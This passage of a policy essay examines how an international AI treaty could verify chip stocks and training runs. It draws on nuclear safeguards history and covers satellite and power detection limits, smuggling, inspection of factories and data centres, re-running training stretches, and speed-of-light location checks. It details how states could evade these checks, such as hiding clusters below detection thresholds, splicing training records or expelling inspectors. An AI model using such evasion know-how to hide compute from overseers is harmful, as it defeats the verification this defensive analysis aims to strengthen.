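After Iraq, the agency's board reaffirmed in 1992 that inspectors could demand special inspections. In March 1995 it confirmed that safeguards must test whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. The board could present this as an existing duty because the model agreement already applied to all nuclear material in a state. In practice, though, inspectors had spent two decades checking the material that states declared.

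In May 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places and take samples, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but acceptance is voluntary, and Egypt, for example, has long declined.

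A critic could conclude from this history that national accounting failed. Inspectors who begin with a government's books tend to look where the government points them, and in Iraq they looked in the wrong buildings for years. Routine checks of declared material exposed none of the three cases. A defector and a lost war exposed the one in Iraq, laboratory chemistry exposed the one in North Korea, and a new reporting requirement exposed the one in South Korea.

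Defenders of national accounts can reply that the IAEA kept and even extended them when it repaired the system. North Korea also shows why the accounts are worth having. Its government had declared that it separated 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, so inspectors could use their samples to show that the declaration was false. Without that declaration, the samples would have shown only that the plant contained some plutonium.

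The defenders have the stronger argument on nuclear material, though their evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody has caught a state running a secret weapons programme while its Additional Protocol was in force. That may be because the protocol deters cheating, or because governments that intend to cheat don't accept it.

The IAEA could keep using national accounts because it gained evidence that no government controlled, but an AI inspectorate may not be able to do the same for chips. Much of the IAEA's evidence was physical residue. A cloth wiped across a surface can pick up plutonium from work that ended years earlier. A chip leaves nothing comparable behind when someone carries it out of a building. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to get its independent evidence from factories, power lines, satellite images and people, and each of these stops working below a certain scale.

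### How much hardware outsiders can already account for

The public record is better than it was a year ago, though the headline figures need careful reading. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier chips, including the 15.7 million that Epoch AI had traced to an owner. They add that Epoch had identified the buildings housing about 15% of the total.

The 20.2 million figure almost certainly measures computing power, not the number of physical chips. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put global AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of global computing power at the end of 2025. The 1.12 million "chips" that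 Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China are 5.5% of 20.2 million, which is consistent with that share. The difference matters for finding hidden chips because newer processors pack in more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, one of Google's TPUv7 processors counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million missing H100 equivalents could be some 430,000 recent processors, which are easier to hide than a million H100s.

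"Traced to an owner" also overstates what is known, because the 15.7 million chips were assigned to buyers by estimate rather than followed individually. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the chip makers' revenue and divides it among their customers. Nvidia has said, for example, that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to split that half between them, then checks the result against each company's reported spending. This is a sensible way to study an industry, but the estimates are imprecise. For Google's own chips alone, they run from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100 equivalents, a range wider than the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for worldwide. Their million is a judgement about what further research could trace, and it would be rash to treat it as the most that a state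 could be hiding.

The figure for buildings has changed most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, three times the share that Koopmanschap and Barten reported. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%, mainly because the world total is so uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave a figure of 44% across 86 sites in September, and its *Data Centers* now lists 99 sites. A small research group using mostly public material has thus located roughly half of the world's AI compute.

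Most of those sites are in the United States, however, and their owners were not hiding them. Epoch usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or a permit, and then looks for the building. When it read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county and recognised Amazon's style of building. American permits are especially useful because backup diesel generators need air-quality approval, and the paperwork often gives their number and size. Other countries publish less, or nothing. Epoch's worldwide coverage of 46% is therefore weak evidence of how much of a secretive state's computing power it would find.

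### Evidence that needs no declaration

Factory and shipping records come closest to an independent opening balance. If TSMC and the memory makers gave inspectors their production figures, and Nvidia its list of serial numbers and buyers, a government that understated its imports would have to explain where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking works for any number of chips, because the factory records each one individually. It becomes unreliable further down the supply chain, because Nvidia often sells to server assemblers instead of the company that will use the chips, and resellers can pass them on. Customs data can fill part of the gap, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines them with domestic production figures to estimate which countries the chips are in. But a government that controls its customs service could falsify that data.

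Satellite images can reveal buildings that no document mentions. Analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, the power demand of roughly 10,000 H100s. At that power, a building of only 2,000 square metres has cooling towers or large water chillers, whereas only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 megawatt the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kilowatts the whole installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

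The 10-megawatt limit is based on a single piece of open research, a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four, all below 4 megawatts. Four misses are little evidence for a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. However, Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Sites well above 10 megawatts can therefore lack the main visual clue even when nobody is trying to hide them. Epoch expects such buildings to become less practical as chips draw more power.

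How much the limit matters depends on the ceiling in the agreement. The table assumes that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, so real runs would take longer.

| Hidden cluster | Power | Visible from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for the building's size | 28 hours | 3 years |
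| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial cooling units | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | 100 kW | Nothing distinctive | 4 months | Over 300 years |

Under the loosest ceiling, a violator in a hurry needs a site the size of a large industrial plant, while under the strictest, a thousand chips in an ordinary building would be enough. As chips improve, the same power supports more computing. Epoch's figures for Colossus 2, the largest known site, imply about 0.85 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so a 10-megawatt site with the same equipment would match nearly 12,000 H100s. A government could also spread its chips across several sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to split a training run between sites with little loss.

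Images can also help reveal when a declared site holds more chips than its register lists. Epoch estimates a building's power from the number and size of its cooling units, and thinks the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. A site that declared 100 megawatts could therefore run at 130 without looking suspicious, and the extra 30 megawatts could power about 30,000 undeclared H100s. Much larger errors are possible, as when Epoch calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another.

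Thermal images can show whether a finished building is running, and Epoch sometimes uses ones taken by drones. But a drone has to fly near the building, and a state can close its airspace.

Electricity records offer a separate clue, since a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten report a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount. An investigator could work through a list of that length, but a search for loads of that size would also find aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The American government had counted 137 such mines in the United States. At 1 megawatt the candidates include large hospitals and cold stores, and at 100 kilowatts there are millions. Inspectors would also need the utility's records, which a cheating government could withhold or alter, and a site that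 generates its own power may not appear in them.

Large data centres also leave a financial trail. Epoch's rule of thumb is $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site costs about $380 million and a 1-megawatt site about $38 million. Bank records and company accounts can expose a smuggler who pays foreign suppliers hundreds of millions of dollars through shell companies. But a government that buys from its own manufacturers in its own currency can hide the spending in its defence budget, where $380 million is a small item.

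The remaining way to catch hidden chips is through people who know about them. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of their six main layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. Human sources can report any kind of violation, including misdescribed use, and governments could set up channels for them without new technology. Their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal or frightened they are. Iraq kept thousands of workers quiet until it lost a war. Small sites are less likely to be exposed, because fewer people work there.

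Intelligence also has to persuade governments that did not collect it. In 1993 the IAEA's board looked at American satellite photographs of North Korea before it backed the special inspection. Ten years later the United States presented the Security Council with intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong. Harack and colleagues expect unilateral methods to show the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power, but doubt that these methods can reliably reveal what the computers are doing. Intercepting a cluster's communications is unlikely to help much with that, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise could confirm an underground site, but only if someone already suspects it and places them nearby.

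Combining these methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Independence is a fair assumption for a company that has not tried to hide its site. But a government that controls the grid, the permit office, the airspace and the police can defeat several methods with one decision, and the combined chance then falls back towards 50%. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they say that the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide and that the whole estimate is highly uncertain.

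### What smuggling suggests about leakage

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep its best AI chips out of China, which tests how well a government can track chips that others are trying to hide. Epoch cites an estimate by the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s (two generations of its leading chip) were smuggled into China in 2024, though the number has significant uncertainty. Reports from 2025 describe further shipments of at least tens of thousands of chips, with some shipments worth several billion dollars. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figures for China, so the 1.12 million above is too low by an unknown amount.

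Epoch estimates that about 2.7 million H100s and sister models were sold in 2024, so the smuggled chips would equal roughly 4% of a year's sales. That loss is too large for arms control, though it may sound tolerable in trade enforcement, because 100,000 H100s are enough for a run at the highest proposed ceiling. Nobody outside China has publicly listed where the smuggled chips are.

The comparison overstates the problem in some ways. Smugglers sell to many buyers, and chips spread across dozens of small clusters do not amount to a hidden supercomputer. A Chinese government that had signed an agreement would also have some reason to police chip imports, which it now has strong reasons to welcome. But the comparison also understates the problem, because the smugglers were mostly private traders working for profit, while a state could use its diplomats, airlines and intelligence service. Chips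 built to verify their own location would make smuggling easier to detect, but the smuggled A100s and H100s were not designed for that.

Smugglers also deal in chip parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of it limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A verifier who tracked only finished chips would miss the smuggled memory.

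### Chips that exist on the first day

The chips already in use when tracking starts are the hardest to account for. They have passed through assemblers, resellers and cloud companies, sometimes in several countries, and the only complete account may be the one their government chooses to give. The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after secretly building six bombs. The government cooperated and its enrichment plant had already closed, but inspectors still had to reconstruct years of the plant's output from operating records to check whether South Africa had declared all its bomb-grade uranium.

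The stock of chips keeps growing while a treaty is being negotiated. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. A year's delay can therefore add more untracked hardware than several earlier years combined. If manufacturers recorded serial numbers now, before there is a treaty to verify, there would be fewer chips to trace later.

A hidden stock of chips also shrinks and becomes outdated. Its chips break, its owner cannot replace them without cheating again, and declared stocks move to better hardware. Under a rule that compared each country with the frontier, chips hidden since the first day would matter less every year. A fixed ceiling offers no such reassurance, because old chips can still perform 10²⁷ operations and better algorithms will make those operations more useful.

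### Chips made in China

Factory tracking has a large gap when a state makes its own chips. Epoch found that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Foreign suppliers have no serial numbers or invoices for those chips.

Analysts disagree about how many AI chips Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a higher estimate than the others. It conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's Ascend processors, SMIC could make tens of millions of them a year, counted as bare pieces of silicon. Epoch's analysis focuses on the memory that each processor needs, and estimates that Nvidia's supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028.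 Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

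That debate is about whether China can catch up, and the sceptics have the stronger evidence, since silicon without memory is not a working AI chip. An inspector would worry instead about the absolute number of chips China can make. One percent of Nvidia's 2025 output alone would be something like 70,000 H100 equivalents, and Nvidia's 2028 output should be much larger. A Chinese industry that was far behind commercially could still make enough chips in a year or so for a training run at the highest proposed ceiling. A run at one of the lower ceilings would need only a small fraction of that number.

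Outsiders can find the largest Chinese data centres. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which would be around 100,000 H100 equivalents. Outsiders know much less about China's total computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to estimate it from open sources, but could only express the hope that the American government keeps a credible secret estimate.

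Chip factories are a better target for verification than data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a covert plant capable of making frontier chips, because such plants are too big and complicated. China's advanced plants are therefore probably known, but their output is uncertain. Foreign memory makers' sales records can help limit estimates of that output as long as Huawei depends on imported or stockpiled memory. This check will weaken as Chinese memory production grows, which Epoch expects by 2028. After that, an independent count would require access to the Chinese factories.

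## Direct international monitoring

Under direct international monitoring, inspectors would work inside chip factories and data halls and keep their own count instead of starting from a government's. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department published in March 1946, went further for nuclear technology and recommended that no government run a dangerous nuclear plant.

### Why the 1946 planners distrusted inspection

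Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, chaired the committee that commissioned the report. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the consultants who wrote it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The consultants first considered letting each country run its own nuclear industry under a ban on bombs, enforced by inspectors, and concluded that this could not provide security. A reactor built for power also produces plutonium. They argued that if only national good faith and foreign policing kept that plutonium out of bombs, the ban would encourage governments to evade it.

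Lilienthal's panel therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and do all the mining. It would also run the refineries, uranium enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors.

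The plan would have made cheating easier to detect by changing what counted as a violation. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out what each mine's output is for. Under the plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so finding anyone else's mine would have been enough to prove a violation, whatever its owner intended. The panel called such a mine a "red light". A government's interference with one of the Authority's plants would have been an equally clear warning.

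The panel also saw practical advantages. The Authority could design its plants to be easy to audit, and could choose not to mine an ore deposit if the output would be hard to track. Because its staff would also do research, they would recognise new ways of cheating. The panel doubted that an agency with only police duties could attract good scientists or keep up with the field.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators to it and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

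Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. Soviet officials expected a pro-American majority at the United Nations to control the Authority, which would have power over mines and factories inside the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of plants that governments would continue to own. Most other members rejected this as too weak. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

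Nobody knows whether the Authority would have caught a country that cheated. The panel's claim about inspection has proved partly wrong, since dozens of countries have run reactors for decades under IAEA inspection without building bombs. But those countries, such as Canada and Japan, had agreed to give up nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, the rivals that most worried Lilienthal's panel, did not open their bomb-making plants to each other during the Cold War. The United States and China today are more like those two rivals than like Canada or Japan.

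### Who collects the data in existing systems

Euratom comes closest to doing without national accounts. Nuclear operators in the European Union report directly to the European Commission, which sends inspectors to check their reports. If an operator or government refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the European Court of Justice to order the inspection. The Euratom treaty also makes the Community the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use, echoing the 1946 proposal for international ownership, although companies keep the right to use them. When the United Kingdom left Euratom, it had to build its own national safeguards system. The arrangement works because the member states share laws and a court that they obey. Euratom's safeguards do not cover material for military use. The IAEA treats Euratom's records as the accounts it must verify.

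Argentina and Brazil had competing nuclear programmes when they set up a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991. Both kept their national accounts, so plants still report to their own national authority, which passes the figures to ABACC, and ABACC passes them to the IAEA. Inspectors from each country test the other's accounts by checking its plants.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, worked in a similar way. Twice a year each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, each with a unique identifier. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and named the base it wanted to see only after its team had arrived in the country. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The inspections were direct, but the inspectors were checking a national declaration.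 Inspections stopped well before the treaty expired in February 2026. Both sides paused them during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, also begins with declarations. Its inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which ended in 2023, so they could count every declared shell. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and declared some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, did not declare everything, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

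Only the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does without national accounts. Its 300 or so stations around the world detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles, so no government has to declare anything. The network detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no comparable signal across a border. An AI inspectorate could send measurements straight to an international centre, as the organisation does, but it would need permission to put sensors inside the buildings where training takes place.

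### Following a batch of chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty that relies heavily on inspectors. Like Scher's earlier work with Thiergart, it comes from MIRI. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, the lowest of the ceilings compared earlier. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger building and use them remotely. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the system through a technical body. The draft leaves chips in private ownership but borrows the "red light" from 1946, treating a hidden cluster of a hundred chips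 as a violation whatever it is computing.

Suppose a cloud company orders 4,000 processors for a data centre in Ohio. Monitoring would begin at the factories. Inspectors would count the processors as they passed their final tests, and the memory stacks that went into them. If each processor needs eight stacks, the batch uses 32,000. If the packaging plant received 33,000, it would have to show that the other 1,000 were in stock or had been scrapped, because they would be enough for 125 unrecorded processors. The draft would stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor properly.

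The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty set a precedent for permanent inspectors at a factory gate. American and Soviet teams could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle leaving certain plants that was large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the plants. A gate check would not be enough for AI chips, because a processor fits in a pocket and its appearance is a poor guide to what it can do. Inspectors would have to count chips inside the plant, where they could tell AI processors from phone chips by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory. To inspect TSMC, they would also need a special arrangement with Taiwan, whose statehood China denies. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

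The inspectors would then record each serial number and seal the crates. A company that wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. The batch would probably go first to a server assembler, which might put eight processors in each machine. Inspectors there would break the seals, match the 4,000 serial numbers to 500 servers and seal the servers. Without inspectors at the assembler, the record would end when the chips arrived, which is roughly the point after which many smuggled chips could no longer be traced.

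In Ohio, inspectors would check the 500 seals, watch the installation and put up cameras that reveal tampering. The 4,000 processors would also appear in the register that the American government must file within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update every 90 days. Because the inspectors would already know about this batch, they could use the register to test the government's honesty. If it listed only 3,900 of them, the inspectors would know which 100 serial numbers were missing.

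After that, inspectors would return without warning and compare a random sample of chips with their own list. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that they could also check security measures and the records of large training runs on these visits, or stay on site permanently. The draft requires every monitored site to be easy to reach, for example within 12 hours of an international airport.

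The draft applies the strict scrapping rule described earlier, so a failed chip stays in the accounts until inspectors certify its destruction. It also bans salvaging parts without permission, so that memory from a failed chip cannot be secretly reused in a new one.

Chips that already exist have no such history. The draft relies on each government to find them, using sales records, compulsory reporting and police powers, while inspectors oversee the process. Scher and colleagues think international inspectors could spot-check the sales data but not review all of it. They acknowledge that this may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines its own search. The treaty text also gives governments 120 days to gather in every cluster of more than 16 chips, but the appendix expects clusters of about that size to take until the second year. Direct monitoring therefore works best for new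 chips, and for existing ones it depends on the same national authorities that would keep a registry.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Knowing that 4,000 processors are in Ohio doesn't show whether they are running a chatbot or training a forbidden model. Chips may eventually be able to report what they are running, but inspectors would first have to trust the chips. The methods in this section use separate equipment that inspectors could attach to existing hardware.

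A network tap copies data as it passes between machines. Training a large model makes chips exchange data constantly in a recognisable pattern, so a tap can show whether the traffic fits the job the operator declared. Baker and colleagues suggest recording a random sample of it. A tap far from the chip captures only some of the traffic, and a closer one captures more. But the fastest links between chips are often proprietary and built into the same package, so tapping them would mean redesigning the equipment. A tap on an encrypted link is useless unless the operator shares the key.

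Other sensors measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. They are simpler than taps and don't read anyone's data, but they provide much less information. An idle chip uses less power than a busy one, and power use follows a different pattern during training than when a chatbot is answering questions. However, the relationship between power and computation also depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the age of the chip.

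Either kind of device could be a cover for spying, so both sides would have to trust it. Baker and colleagues suggest that every country use the same simple, published designs. The host could keep the devices off the internet, scan them and take some apart, while the inspectors checked that nobody had opened the rest.

Inspectors can also repeat part of the training. A developer normally saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Starting from one copy, inspectors could run the declared program on the declared data and check whether they get the next copy. Suppose the developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and has falsified 5% of them. Re-running 59 stretches at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of testing a false one, using about 6% of the original computation.

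Baker and colleagues describe an operator who cheats by joining the records of two different runs, so that only the stretch containing the join is false. A sample of 59 stretches out of 1,000 would miss it about 94% of the time, so inspectors also need tests that take little enough computing to run on every stretch, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights. An operator could also write a program that looks like training but loads a result prepared in advance. Requiring random starting weights and a random order of data would block many of these tricks. But the order cannot be random in reinforcement learning where the model generates its own training data as it goes, and developers now use that method heavily.

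Re-running also requires computers that both sides trust. The inspectors must be sure the host has not tampered with the computers, and the host must be sure its models cannot leak out. Baker and colleagues would have the inspectors supply and operate the machines while the host controls the building and everything that leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order".

Compute accounting puts these pieces together. The earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 H100s took it for granted that inspectors knew how many chip-hours each job had used. In practice they would have to estimate that from the size of the job:

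Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The centre has 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days, and an H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at its peak. Suppose inspectors have confirmed declared jobs that add up to 10²⁵ operations. If the jobs ran at 40% of peak speed, they used about 6.9 million chip-hours, leaving only about 0.3 million. If they ran at 50%, which Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve in training, they used about 5.6 million. The other 1.6 million would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, which is three times the ceiling in the draft treaty but only 0.3% of the highest ceiling proposed.

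An honest operator with inefficient software and a cheat with efficient software could therefore declare the same jobs and use the same number of chip-hours. A simple electricity meter may not tell them apart either, since both have kept their chips busy all month. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume high efficiency, so that a cheat cannot conceal extra work by understating efficiency, and offer technical help to honest operators who fall short. They also propose checking whether each job's pattern of power use matches what the declared work should produce, but they don't know whether an operator could finish a job in fewer hours and keep the same pattern.

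Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by making forbidden work physically difficult. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body limit those connections, so that an inspector could check the cables instead of the software. The 1946 panel hoped to do something similar by "denaturing" nuclear fuel, altering it so that it could not be used in bombs, but denatured plutonium turned out to be a much weaker barrier than the panel thought. Limits on connections could also fail if developers learn to train models over slow cables, and the draft treaty restricts research on training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. Where no method gives enough assurance, the treaty requires the chips to be switched off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.

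### What exists and what is still a design

Inspectors already have most of what they would need to track a chip's location. According to figures Scher and colleagues quote, the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals in place worldwide. Data centres are no harder to film than nuclear plants, but they contain far more objects to seal, and owners replace those objects more often. The main remaining questions are how many inspectors the system would need and what secrets the cameras would record.

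Checking use is at a much earlier stage. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies for it did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. They expect operators could get round the taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Experiments on re-running have been limited, though some found that random variation between honest runs was small compared with the signs of cheating. Google also trained the first version of its Gemini model on equipment that gives the same result each time, so exact repetition is possible for at least one large developer that makes its own chips.

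*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from one of the main machine-learning conferences, gives a more detailed design for a tap: a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic and process it for later checking in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic, and someone would still need to analyse the evidence and decide whether the work broke the rules. Like any device attached to a known cluster, the gateway would also not cover undeclared chips.

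A government that wanted direct monitoring soon could therefore have cameras, seals and serial numbers, but would have to rely on crude limits to control how chips are used, such as connecting them with slow cables or switching them off.

### The host government is still there

Direct monitoring depends on the cooperation of the country being inspected, although supporters can claim that it doesn't depend on that country's honesty. The host issues visas, controls the airport and roads, supplies the electricity that runs the cameras, and can send the inspectors home.

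Governments have used all of these powers. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. Iran took down 27 of the agency's cameras in 2022. Even the test-ban network depends on its host governments. In August 2019, several Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity stopped sending data after a deadly explosion during a Russian weapons test. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary.

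Under the draft treaty, inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of every member of the executive council. At first the only members would be the United States and China, the two most important hosts, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the members of the team. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such a "challenge inspection" goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. That rule is much harder for a suspect to exploit, but no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because accusing another government is politically risky. Once the United States and China agree to an inspection under the draft treaty, the host has 24 hours to let the team in. Officials from other countries could watch the site and search vehicles in the meantime, which matters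 because a thousand chips in eight-processor servers would fit in a few lorries.

Defenders of inspection reply that refusing inspectors is itself a warning to other governments. The 1946 panel made this argument about seized plants, and Baker and colleagues make it about AI. Other governments may be unsure whether a secret violation has happened, but they learn of an expulsion the same day. A government that wants to cheat would rather keep the inspectors and deceive them, so the power to expel them is less useful to it than it seems.

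The reply is right about expulsion, but nobody can tell from a refusal what is happening inside. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, then built a bomb and tested it in 2006. Iraq kept inspectors out from December 1998 until November 2002, but American intelligence was wrong that it had rebuilt its banned weapons. Smaller obstructions are harder still to interpret, because a late visa or a power cut in the camera room may be an accident.

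Other governments would also have less time to respond with AI than with uranium. North Korea needed almost four years to go from expelling the inspectors to its first test. A government that expelled them from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in about three hours at peak speed. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling below the level they consider dangerous, so breaking it would not immediately produce a dangerous model. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about twelve days, and 10²⁷ almost four months. Other governments might be able to organise a response within four months, but are unlikely to manage it within twelve days. Gathering chips into large sites makes them easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable, but it also lets a government that abandons the treaty use them at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips would give a longer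 warning, possibly a decade or more, but want to keep the benefits of using them.

If China expelled the inspectors, the other parties would still have the serial number of every chip that inspectors had counted at TSMC and tracked to a Chinese data centre, and could calculate the most computing power those chips could supply. They would have the same kind of record for chips made in China only if inspectors had been working inside the Chinese factories, and that count would stop on the day the inspectors left.

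## Controls built into the chips

A chip with the right functions built in could keep reporting after the inspectors had left, or stop working when its permission to run expired. Other governments could then rely on the chip's signature and the speed of light instead of the word of the government holding it. If that worked fully, it would remove the main weakness of national accounting.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring and enforcing AI rules and rates how close each is to use. Most of those that would sit in or beside the chip involve location checks, signed attestation, expiring licences, limits on linking chips, or a combined design called FlexHEG.

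### Finding a chip by timing its reply

In a location check, a server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server's operator learns which chip replied and the greatest distance it can be from the server.

That distance depends on the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so

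Maximum distance = speed × reply time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of reply time adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 100 kilometres if it travels through fibre. A careful verifier uses the larger figure, because radio signals travel at almost the vacuum speed.

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that its owner has declared in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The cable takes an indirect route of 450 kilometres, so the signal needs 2.25 milliseconds each way. The chip and the network equipment add another 1.5 milliseconds, so the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds. This means the chip is no more than 900 kilometres away. The nearest part of China, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. A reply from Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25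 milliseconds however good the connection.

The area within 900 kilometres also includes southern Thailand and much of Sumatra, so this one reply does not show that the chip is in Malaysia. Only 2 of the 6 milliseconds come from the straight-line distance. The detour, the slower speed of fibre and the equipment account for the other 4, which add 600 kilometres to the limit. Servers nearer the chip would narrow the area where it could be, as would several servers whose circles overlap. Ansari cites an analysis by Brass and Aarne that puts the number of servers needed at "several dozen".

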